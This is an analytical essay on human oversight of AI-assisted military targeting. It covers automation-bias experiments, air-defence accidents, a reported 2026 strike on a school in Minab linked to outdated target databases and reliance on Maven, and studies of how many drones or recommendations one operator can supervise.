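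The comparison with human analysts is also limited because it is relative. If officers approve too many strikes recommended by a colleague and slightly fewer recommended by a computer, they show no special deference to AI but may still approve too many of its targets. It is unclear whether the reluctance was a fault, since that depends on whether the AI's intelligence was as reliable as the human officers'. A soldier who doesn't know this may reasonably want more information before approving a strike that could kill many civilians.

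Some influences on approval are unrelated to the quality of the intelligence. According to the same reader of Schneier's blog, men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Another reader wondered whether soldiers were more careful because researchers were watching, and contrasted the result with reports that Israeli officers took as little as 20 seconds to approve suspects suggested by Lavender, a system that searches data for suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, the rules mattered more than trust in the software, as Lindsay suggested for Gaza, and a laboratory test of individual officers would not show this.

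### Two opposite failures in air defence

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three people. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles and can engage them automatically. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in its automated tracking and in its identification of friendly aircraft. Human errors also contributed, as did an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

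In Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, the ethicist Heather Roff discusses friendly-fire incidents in which the screen displayed a message that amounted to "if you take no action I will fire." The operators had a short time to intervene and didn't. Roff calls this automation bias, but it may also have resulted from too little time, or from training that taught crews to leave the system alone. Participants in the experiments had to enter an answer before anything happened, whereas a system that fires by default will fire even if the operator is still unsure when time runs out.

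The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, made the opposite mistake in the Persian Gulf in 1988. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement.

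They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. The outcome supports them, but algorithm aversion may be too simple an explanation. A crew that expects an attack can misread or overlook a correct display without having any opinion about computers. The drone crew in Uruzgan treated their human analysts' reports of children in a similar way. If the crew of the *Vincennes* would have dismissed the same warning from a colleague, more trust in algorithms would not have helped much.

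Together, the two cases show that simply telling crews to trust the system more, or less, won't work. More scepticism might have saved the three airmen, but it could have made the error on the *Vincennes* more likely. A crew can't know in advance when the system will be right, so it needs some way to check each identification on the screen.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that measured responses to wrong advice differ in what people could check, what they knew about errors and how much time they had.

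| Participants | Their own evidence | Warning | Time | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian trainees (Dobos and colleagues) | The person on video | Labels could be wrong | Clips of about 20 seconds | No detectable effect |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Part of an aircraft, with good recognition skills | Some advisers still in testing | 7 or 10 seconds to identify | About 8% changed to the wrong answer |
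| Comparable civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | Part of an aircraft, with poor recognition skills | Some advisers still in testing | 7 or 10 seconds to identify | About 18% changed to the wrong answer |
| Robot's partners (Holbrook and colleagues) | Memory of a brief image | The robot could be wrong | No limit on deliberation | About 38% changed to the wrong answer |

The best explanation for the disagreement between the studies is that people follow wrong advice more often when their own evidence is worse, though the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to prove it. Results within the studies also support this explanation. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and those who had done better in practice changed fewer. The answers that the robot's partners changed were mostly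 ones they had been unsure about.

The difference also exists on a single screen. An officer who sees a yellow box on live video can look at the truck inside it, as the Australian trainees looked at the person with the camera. An officer who sees only a merged symbol and can't open the records behind it has no more evidence to check it against than the robot's partners had. One unit could therefore review boxes well and symbols badly, and a single figure for its automation bias would not describe how it reviews either one.

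General warnings explain less, because the Australian trainees knew the labels could be wrong and the robot's partners knew the same of the robot, yet only the trainees held to their own judgement. A general warning, like a track record, applies to every recommendation, so it can turn an officer into officer B without helping her decide which recommendation to refuse. A more specific warning, such as that the detector often fails on covered vehicles, would give her a reason to recheck this truck but not the next one.

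Time pressure does not explain the pattern either. The robot's partners could think for as long as they liked, and they followed wrong advice most often. They had no more evidence to look at, so thinking longer could only take them back over the same faint memory. Critics are right to demand enough time for a review, but the time helps most when an officer can use it to get new information, such as from another drone pass.

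The effect of workload is largely untested. The aircraft rounds were short and the pictures partly hidden, but participants judged one picture at a time, while the lieutenant at Langley had to follow 30 chats and ten screens. Fatigue and competing tasks would probably make people check less, but these experiments can't show how much less.

The experiments may overstate how well people in a headquarters would resist wrong advice, for two reasons. In the aircraft and robot studies, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had their own judgement to defend. A Maven user often first sees a target as a box or an entry on a list, so the system's answer comes first. In the Australian study, the labels appeared together with the video, which is closer to normal use, but the trainees could see the evidence for themselves.

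The advice was also wrong far more often than a useful system's would be, about half the time in the aircraft and robot studies. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who finds an error every few minutes keeps looking for more, but after approving 200 correct recommendations in a row, she will probably look less closely at the next, with good reason. Operators of a more accurate system may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. If a system's errors fall from 100 to 20 in every 1,000 recommendations, but operators catch 40 percent of them instead of 80, the number that get through drops only from 20 to 12.

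## Can operators tell what the filter left out?

An officer who doubts a yellow box on her screen can zoom in on the truck inside it. If the software never drew a box around the truck, she has no particular reason to zoom in there.

Filters leave out options and facts as well as objects. A list of proposed actions may not include waiting, and a target can appear on the screen without the one fact that would have stopped the strike. The site in Minab that US missiles hit on 28 February 2026 was on the American target list, but the list did not show that it was a school.

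### Why absence is harder to judge than error

People are slow to learn from the absence of something, even in very simple tasks. In *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (1980), Newman, Wolff and Hearst had students work out which of several groups of symbols counted as correct. The students found the rule far more easily when the correct group contained a particular symbol than when it lacked that symbol.

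Automated alerts can make people worse at noticing whatever the alerts don't cover. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, published in 1999. Students did a simulated flight task in which they had to watch a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to important events but occasionally missed one. The students with the aid caught 59 percent of the events it missed, while students without it caught 97 percent of the same events. Both groups could see the gauges, which were always right.

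The aided students therefore missed 41 percent of these events with the evidence in front of them. A Maven user may not have that evidence, since the raw video often isn't on her screen. But the students had few gauges to watch, and an unaided person with thousands of hours of video would catch far less than 97 percent.

Marking some targets can also draw people's attention away from others. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, another paper from 1999, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had people search for objects hidden in terrain. Cues on a display helped them find the targets they expected but made them more likely to overlook unexpected ones. A yellow box around a truck could likewise make someone miss a launcher at the edge of the picture that they would otherwise have noticed.

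Even an officer who remembers to consider what the map leaves out has to know how strongly an empty patch suggests that nothing is there. Suppose intelligence gives a one-in-ten chance that a launcher is at the farm, and the map shows nothing there. The detector finds 95 percent of uncovered launchers but only 20 percent of those under tarpaulins, and wrongly flags 2 percent of other objects. The empty patch lowers the chance of a launcher to about 0.6 percent if it would be uncovered, but only to about 8 percent if it would be under a tarpaulin.

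| What lies behind the empty patch | Chance that a launcher is there |
|---|---|
| No sensor covered the farm | 10% |
| A sensor covered it, and any launcher would be under a tarpaulin | 8% |
| A sensor covered it, and any launcher would be in the open | 0.6% |

An officer who knows the 95 percent figure but not the problem with tarpaulins would treat the farm as almost certainly clear, when the real risk could be about 15 times what she thinks.

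### How a list steers the choice

A shortened list can look complete even to people who know the subject. In *Fault Trees*, published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people how often various causes keep a car from starting. One group saw six specific causes and a category for "all other problems", and put about 8 percent of failures in that category. A second group saw the list without three of the specific causes, including the ignition system. Based on the first group's estimates, the second group should have put about 47 percent of failures under "all other problems", but it put only 14 percent there. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

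An officer can always suggest waiting, even if the screen offers only aircraft and bombs, but people often don't give an answer unless it is listed. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) reports experiments in which Schuman and Presser offered an explicit "no opinion" option to only some respondents. Everyone was free to say they didn't know, but including the option typically raised the share who gave that answer by around 20 percentage points. Listing "watch for another hour" or "do not strike" would probably lead more officers to consider these options.

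The order of a list also affects what people choose from it. *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke, Joachims and colleagues, 2007) tracked students' eyes as they used a search engine. In some trials the researchers secretly changed the order of the results. The students still strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions further down were more relevant. They looked more carefully when the ranking was bad, but not carefully enough to do as well as they did with the original order. This gives some support to Sharkey's worry about ranked target lists.

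Defaults can have a larger effect. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Forty-two percent agreed when they had to opt in, 82 percent when they had to opt out, and 79 percent when there was no default. The same intelligence may therefore lead to more strikes if an officer has to untick the entries she rejects on a target list than if she has to tick the ones she approves. The Patriot batteries that fired unless someone stopped them had an opt-out default.

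Wording affects decisions even when the facts are complete. In an experiment from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same options were worded as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, only 22 percent did. A commander may likewise react differently to "a 90 percent chance of no civilian deaths" and "a 10 percent chance of killing civilians".

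None of these participants chose military targets, and most had little at stake. NATO's procedure also includes a question about leaving a target alone, which should make the option of not striking easier to remember. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues found in *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance* (1987) that people who had to think up their own solutions to a problem, without a list, also missed many good ones. A software-generated list could well contain more useful options than an officer would think of alone, but the danger is that she treats it as complete.

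### How the school stayed on the target list

Most public knowledge of the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and more than two dozen other people, all anonymous. CNN's reports from July rely mainly on three unnamed sources. Satellite images and outside researchers' work provide independent evidence for some of the steps.

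The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, a base of Iran's most powerful armed force. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes images from 2013 in which the school and the base still shared a compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

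In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, the targeting database. At least two other intelligence databases also lack such a link, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Bloomberg's earlier reporting. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

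Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defence secretary in July that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target (Kaine, 2026). This complicates the explanation that nobody had looked at the file for years. Repeated reviews can make an old, incorrect record seem more reliable if nobody takes a new look at the building.

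Old images don't fully explain the mistake either. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* repeats a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But the walls and the playground were already there in 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or people may have looked at a school and seen the military building they expected.

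CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, before the war, commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Common Dreams, which summarises CNN's original report, quotes the warning that the information "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists.

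They had little time, because the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Haste is harder to justify for pre-planned targets than for a missile launcher that might drive away. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially when a country chooses when to start the operation.

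No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme behind the reviews, which began in 2022 and called for real-time mapping of civilians near a target. The administration ended the programme in 2025.

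A review might still have missed the school, since the reviewers could have consulted the same database. The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former official in its civilian-protection office and one of the few people to speak on the record, told the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*) that staff knew the list was out of date. Cuts to his office had stopped it from updating the list.

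Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. It isn't clear why they believed this.

Missiles hit the building on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran, at about 10:45 according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Teachers had already begun calling parents to collect their children because of the bombing elsewhere. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead and identified 123 of them as children, all aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults.

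### The dispute over AI's role

Early accounts blamed people. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought reflected a common human mistake in war. Albergotti's unnamed sources likewise blamed the people who had compiled the target list. By September, officials involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven.

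Palantir responds that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. But they added that users of such tools often come to believe things about them that differ from the contract.

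The accounts differ partly because they address different questions. Maven may have worked as Palantir built it, while people trusted it to do something it didn't do. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also reports former officials' view that the systems largely performed as programmed and that people may be unable to keep up. Nothing in the public record suggests that software independently decided to attack a school. The site came from an existing database, and people reviewed and approved it.

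All these sources have interests to protect. An official who managed the database and a company that sells the software each have a reason to stress the failings of the other's system. Their accounts agree that the classification was wrong and that the information needed to correct it existed, but they agree much less on why nobody used it.

The Pentagon has not published its report, which could settle some of this. According to lawmakers, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. An official told CNN that the report was delayed because the failures went back years, involved many layers and needed further examination. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to hold it until after the elections. The findings were still not public in late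 November, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, a summary of O'Connor's article by the Iranian news agency ABNA. After the Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

The secrecy may also have kept other operators from learning about the filter. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the information could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but one of CNN's sources said both could have happened at once.

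### Missing data, bypassed warnings and false beliefs

The record that reviewers used did not show that the site was a school. Officials familiar with the inquiry said that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout the process, according to The New Indian Express. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is good advice, but the only obvious reason to question this entry was its age. The remedy for missing data is to connect the databases and make someone responsible for carrying corrections between them.

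Commanders reportedly did know about the age warnings and went ahead anyway, so a better display would not have solved this. Someone needed the time to check the targets, or the authority to take unchecked ones off the first day's list.

The public accounts describe warnings about the intelligence behind a whole list of targets, and nobody has reported one that identified this building as a school. If checking each of 1,000 old targets took two hours, fifty analysts working ten hours a day would finish in four days. At that rate, a warning about one building would have taken two hours to follow up, while a warning about the whole list meant delaying the war or starting with fewer targets. Commanders may have thought four days was too long to wait. But the pressure on them came from the Trump administration's order, not from an enemy attack that left no time to plan.

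The belief that Maven would catch stale data may have done harm in a less visible way. The lack of an alert is evidence that a record is sound only if the software checks the record's age and consistency. An officer who wrongly believed that it did would have more confidence in the unmarked entry for the school, and less reason to look further, than an officer who viewed the same entry without that belief.

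This belief is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of warnings in the databases, since at least some software was flagging old intelligence. One possible explanation is that the alerts appeared in the platform where staff developed the targets but not on the Maven screens that others used later. Those later users would then have assumed that no warnings meant no problems. The published report should establish whether this happened, since the public accounts don't.

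It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. For armies that rely on vetting to catch this kind of error, it would be more worrying if analysts vetted the target and still missed the school than if commanders skipped the step.

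### Ways to expose what is missing

An army can look for missed targets by sampling the objects its software rejected. Random samples have to be large when targets are rare, but staff can start with the objects that scored just below the cut-off. Suppose six of the ten missed targets in the earlier example are among the 500 highest-scoring rejects. Checking those 500 could uncover all six with much less work than a random search, but it would not find a launcher that scored close to zero because it was under a tarpaulin.

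Reviewers will also miss some of the targets they are shown. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images for tools in a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Real targets are even rarer among the rejected objects in the example. With a 30 percent miss rate, reviewers would need to check about 3,550 objects, instead of 2,500, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one target.

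Sampling rejected objects would not have saved the school, because the filter had accepted it. To catch this kind of error, an army has to sample the list itself and have analysts identify each sampled building from new images, without seeing its official classification. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong. A sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has about a 96 percent chance. But the school itself would have only a 15 percent chance of being in the larger sample. If it was not sampled, the check would have protected the children only if the errors it found had persuaded commanders to delay the rest of the list.

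Showing the age of data is easier, but one date can mislead. If the screen displays only the date of the last review, a target that staff revalidated last month looks current even if nobody has examined a new image since 2013. An officer needs to see when someone first classified the site, when a sensor last photographed it and when a person last checked the classification against a photograph. She also needs to know if most entries are old. If 900 of 1,000 carry the same warning, it doesn't help her decide which to check first. Even a recent date doesn't show that the person who examined the image identified the site correctly.

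A list of courses of action can include fixed entries for waiting, gathering more information and not striking. These are easy to add, and the survey experiments suggest that more people would then consider these options. But staff could fill in the entries carelessly, or word them so that waiting looks foolish next to the strike they prefer. A fixed entry also can't supply an option that nobody thought to include.

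A second search can use different criteria from the first. Maven's users had asked which sites were worth attacking. Someone could also have searched public sources and the unconnected databases for any sign of civilian life at each set of coordinates. A search of the tool that the analyst used in 2019 might have turned up the note. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that evidence was also publicly available online. Albergotti adds that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

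Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person, according to The Decoder. Palantir has since added a similar re-check to Maven. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, thinks armies need tools made specifically to reduce civilian harm, not just faster ways to find targets, ABNA reports.

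The second search could save a lot of time. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the second search flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Analysts would have 116 targets to examine, 18 of them wrong. At two hours per target, fifty analysts could finish in less than half a day, instead of the four days needed to check all 1,000. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a useful check could have fitted into even a very tight schedule.

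A second search helps only if its sources don't share the first one's errors. The outdated no-strike list might have added false reassurance, and public maps can also be wrong. A village school may have no website, and an enemy who knows about the check can register a bunker as a clinic. In the example, the second search would also fail to flag two mistaken targets, and officers would probably trust those two more because they had passed another check.

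## How many options and machines can one person supervise?

Every extra check on a target list takes up an operator's time. Armed forces are also giving each operator more machines to watch and more proposals to judge, which leaves less time for each one.

Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Ukrainian companies are trying to let one person control several drones instead. With a system named Pasika, drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. Another company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success with one operator, one scout drone and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. Swarmer says it has since tested swarms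 of up to 25 drones.

An operator with 25 drones can't pilot each one. In *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations, the human still sets the mission's aims and limits, authorises actions and handles situations the software can't resolve.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore keeps the hardest parts of the work and loses the easy parts that used to provide practice.

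Bainbridge cited older research showing that even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. People also get worse at tasks they no longer do by hand. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

A supervisor also has to know what has been happening. Someone who has run a process by hand for an hour already understands its current state, while a supervisor who steps in after an alarm has to work it out in minutes or seconds. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most reliable systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training.

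If a drone navigates by itself until jamming cuts off its GPS, its pilot flies by hand only when flying is hardest. Something similar could happen to an officer who spends a year reviewing the yellow boxes a detector draws and rarely searches raw video. If the detector starts to fail in the first snow of winter, she will have to search the raw video herself, with little practice at it.

Robotics researchers call this the "out-of-the-loop" problem. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes it to operators no longer being involved in the task, losing track of its progress, and not trusting the system or one another. In earlier work, the same researchers found that operators did better when they could control both the overall goal and the individual robots. This suggests that some hands-on work is worth keeping even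 when the machines could manage without it, although their robots were building things, not operating in combat.

### The fan-out formula

Engineers call the number of machines that one person can run at the same time "fan-out". Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an early equation for it and a way to measure it. The usual version is:

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

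Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the formula gives 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can give four others 15 seconds each and return to the first when it needs her again.

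Real operators rarely keep to such a schedule. Two drones may need help at once, or one may need help without the operator noticing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds this waiting time to the model. If a drone waits 15 seconds before each interaction, the interaction takes up 30 seconds instead of 15, and the number of drones one operator can supervise falls to 60 / 30 + 1 = 3.

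In simulations, counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting came from the operator's loss of situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator only had to handle exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36 percent.

Operators also have to guess how long they can leave a machine alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's actual ability limits what the team can achieve, and the team falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets less accurate. An operator who trusts a drone too little checks it more than necessary, and one who trusts it too much leaves it in trouble. The two most common fan-out models overestimated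 what the teams in the study achieved.

A more worrying problem for targeting is that the formula gives a higher number of drones the less time the operator spends checking each target. If each drone finds a possible target once an hour and the operator spends 20 minutes checking each one, she can supervise 60 / 20 + 1 = 4 drones. If she approves each one after 20 seconds, the formula gives 181. That looks like a huge gain in efficiency, and only the words "acceptable level" in the definition rule it out. Someone has to decide what an acceptable review is before anyone calculates how many drones an operator can supervise.

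### Swarms that coordinate themselves

The formula assumes that machines work independently and each needs its own share of the operator's attention, which isn't true of a self-coordinating swarm. If an operator can order "search these ten blocks" once and the drones divide the blocks among themselves, the order takes the same 15 seconds for 50 drones as for five. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that spreading one command over many robots greatly reduces the interaction time per robot. The paper cites earlier estimates that one operator can manage eight to twelve robots, and self-coordination can raise that number far higher.

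An operator who no longer directs each drone has to understand how the drones coordinate. Russia's V2U attack drones, for example, have wings of different colours. According to The Straits Times, the red drone might attack the most important target and the orange one the next. If the second drone detects that the first one missed, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack before its turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. An operator who knows only the order of attack could therefore be wrong to expect the third target to be safe for now.

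A swarm can also filter targets before its operator sees them. *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021) had one person supervise four simulated groups of robots, each of which used rules modelled on insect colonies to pick the best of several targets. The original rules could favour a poor target over a good one if the poor one was easier to evaluate, so the researchers changed them to reduce this bias. With the new rules, unsupervised groups decided more slowly but were 57 percent more accurate when the best target was the harder one to evaluate. Teams with a human supervisor were 25 percent more accurate on difficult decisions, and the supervisor had to intervene less. The new rules helped even supervised teams, so human supervision had not made up for the original bias.

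How much an operator can do also depends on where the swarm makes its decisions. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) compare swarms that take orders from a central node with decentralised swarms, whose members decide among themselves. They think approving individual actions becomes virtually impossible in decentralised swarms, and that real-time supervision doesn't suit them well either. An operator can still set limits beforehand, or review what the swarm did and change its later behaviour.

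They recommend central control with backup command nodes and several communication paths. They base their comparison on trends in the literature, not on an experiment of their own. The comparison also suggests a conflict for armed forces, because decentralised swarms cope best when an enemy jams the radio links but give their operators the least influence while they work.

Most of the human control over such a swarm has to come before launch. The commander needs to know which area the drones will search, what they will treat as a target, what they will do if they lose contact, and what makes them stop. An army could test this knowledge by asking her to predict what the swarm will do if half its drones fail, then running the exercise and comparing the result with her prediction.

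### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the largest field test of swarm supervision. Its five-year OFFSET programme aimed to let one person deploy up to 250 air and ground robots in a built-up area. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's swarm commander in the final exercise, at a US Army urban training site.

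The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and chose from a set of "plays", much as a quarterback does in American football. The commander could adjust a play slightly before sending it to many robots at once. A drone with a low battery requested a replacement and flew home without a human decision. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from body-sensor data.

The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. Adams writes in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the spikes lasted three to five minutes and usually came in very stressful conditions, such as winds of 29 miles an hour. Workload also rose while the commander adjusted a play, then fell sharply after he or she sent it. Other team members still charged batteries and put the robots out, so the missions needed more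 than one person.

OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots through a mission. It is weaker evidence that the person understands what the robots are doing, since a swarm can finish a search while its commander is mistaken about which streets it covered. Three minutes of overload may do no harm during a search but may do a great deal if a strike needs approval in those minutes.

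### Why delivery pilots coped and inspection pilots struggled

Two later studies seem to disagree about what happens as the number of drones rises. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised simulated flights over the Dallas area, first with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and later with 80 to 100. Their estimated workload never reached overload. They answered about 93 percent of questions about the situation correctly with fewer drones and 96 percent with more, and the researchers conclude that their results debunk the theory that more drones mean worse performance.

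The pilots in *FleetScape* (2026) struggled more, although they supervised far fewer drones. Six experienced pilots used a mixed-reality display to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening. The totals in the last row are the published averages multiplied by the number of drones.

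| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Grasp of how many buildings had finished surfaces (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

The pilots covered more than twice as many points with 15 drones as with five, but they knew much less about the state of their drones. An organisation that measured only the area covered would choose 15. Most of the professionals thought five was realistic outside a simulator. One said that ten would be "pushing it" and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only six participants and their scores varied widely.

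The best explanation for the difference is how often the drones needed a person's help. Wing's drones take orders, deliver and return by themselves. Their pilots could do little except pause the system or order drones to land, and the study left out those actions. In the inspection task, pilots had to rescue drones that lost their GPS position, and such failures became more frequent as the fleet grew. A pilot supervising 100 drones that each need help once every ten hours would have to step in every six minutes on average, while a pilot supervising 15 drones that each need help every 15 minutes would have to step in every minute.

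This is reassuring for deliveries, but an enemy can cause many exceptions at once. If jamming disrupts 30 drones at the same moment and each needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator won't reach the last one for more than seven minutes. A fleet that one person can supervise on an average day could therefore be too large in the first minutes of an attack.

The Wing study's high average obscures how slowly some pilots reacted to a change in the weather. Near the end of each session, the researchers changed the text of the weather report to conditions in which the pilots should have paused deliveries. In the sessions with fewer drones, four of the six pilots had not reacted about two minutes later, when the researchers asked a question. Three still had not reacted after more than five minutes. In the later sessions with more drones, only one pilot missed the change, probably because the others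 had learned to expect it.

Adams and colleagues add that the briefings before the sessions influenced the weather results, and the pilots were reading a plain-text slide instead of their usual weather tools. Even so, the weather event was the only one that required the pilots to act, and they rated their workload as too low throughout. These ratings fit better with Bainbridge's warning about displays on which little happens than with the usual fear of overload.

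The number of drones can also change suddenly, because some crash or another operator hands some over. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched short clips of drone swarms and said which colour of drone had disappeared. They were less accurate when the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next than when its size stayed the same. After it shrank by just two, they often still felt as burdened as before. The participants were members of the public doing a simple task online, but the result suggests that an officer who takes over a colleague's drones may need a moment before making any serious decision.

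### Six thousand options in an hour

Software can increase the number of proposed options much faster than the number of drones. In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force held DASH 2, the second of its experiments with software for battle managers, in Las Vegas. Six company teams and one military team had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target.

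Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to review 6,000, so keeping up with the software would take 50 officers. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. If these rates applied to all 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid at 70 percent and 600 at 90 percent.

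Nobody would try to read all 6,000 solutions to the 20 problems, an average of 300 per problem. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) notes that the software ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. An officer who reads the top five for each problem, at 30 seconds each, needs 50 minutes. She sees only 100 of the 6,000 options, fewer than 2 percent, so the ranking is another filter.

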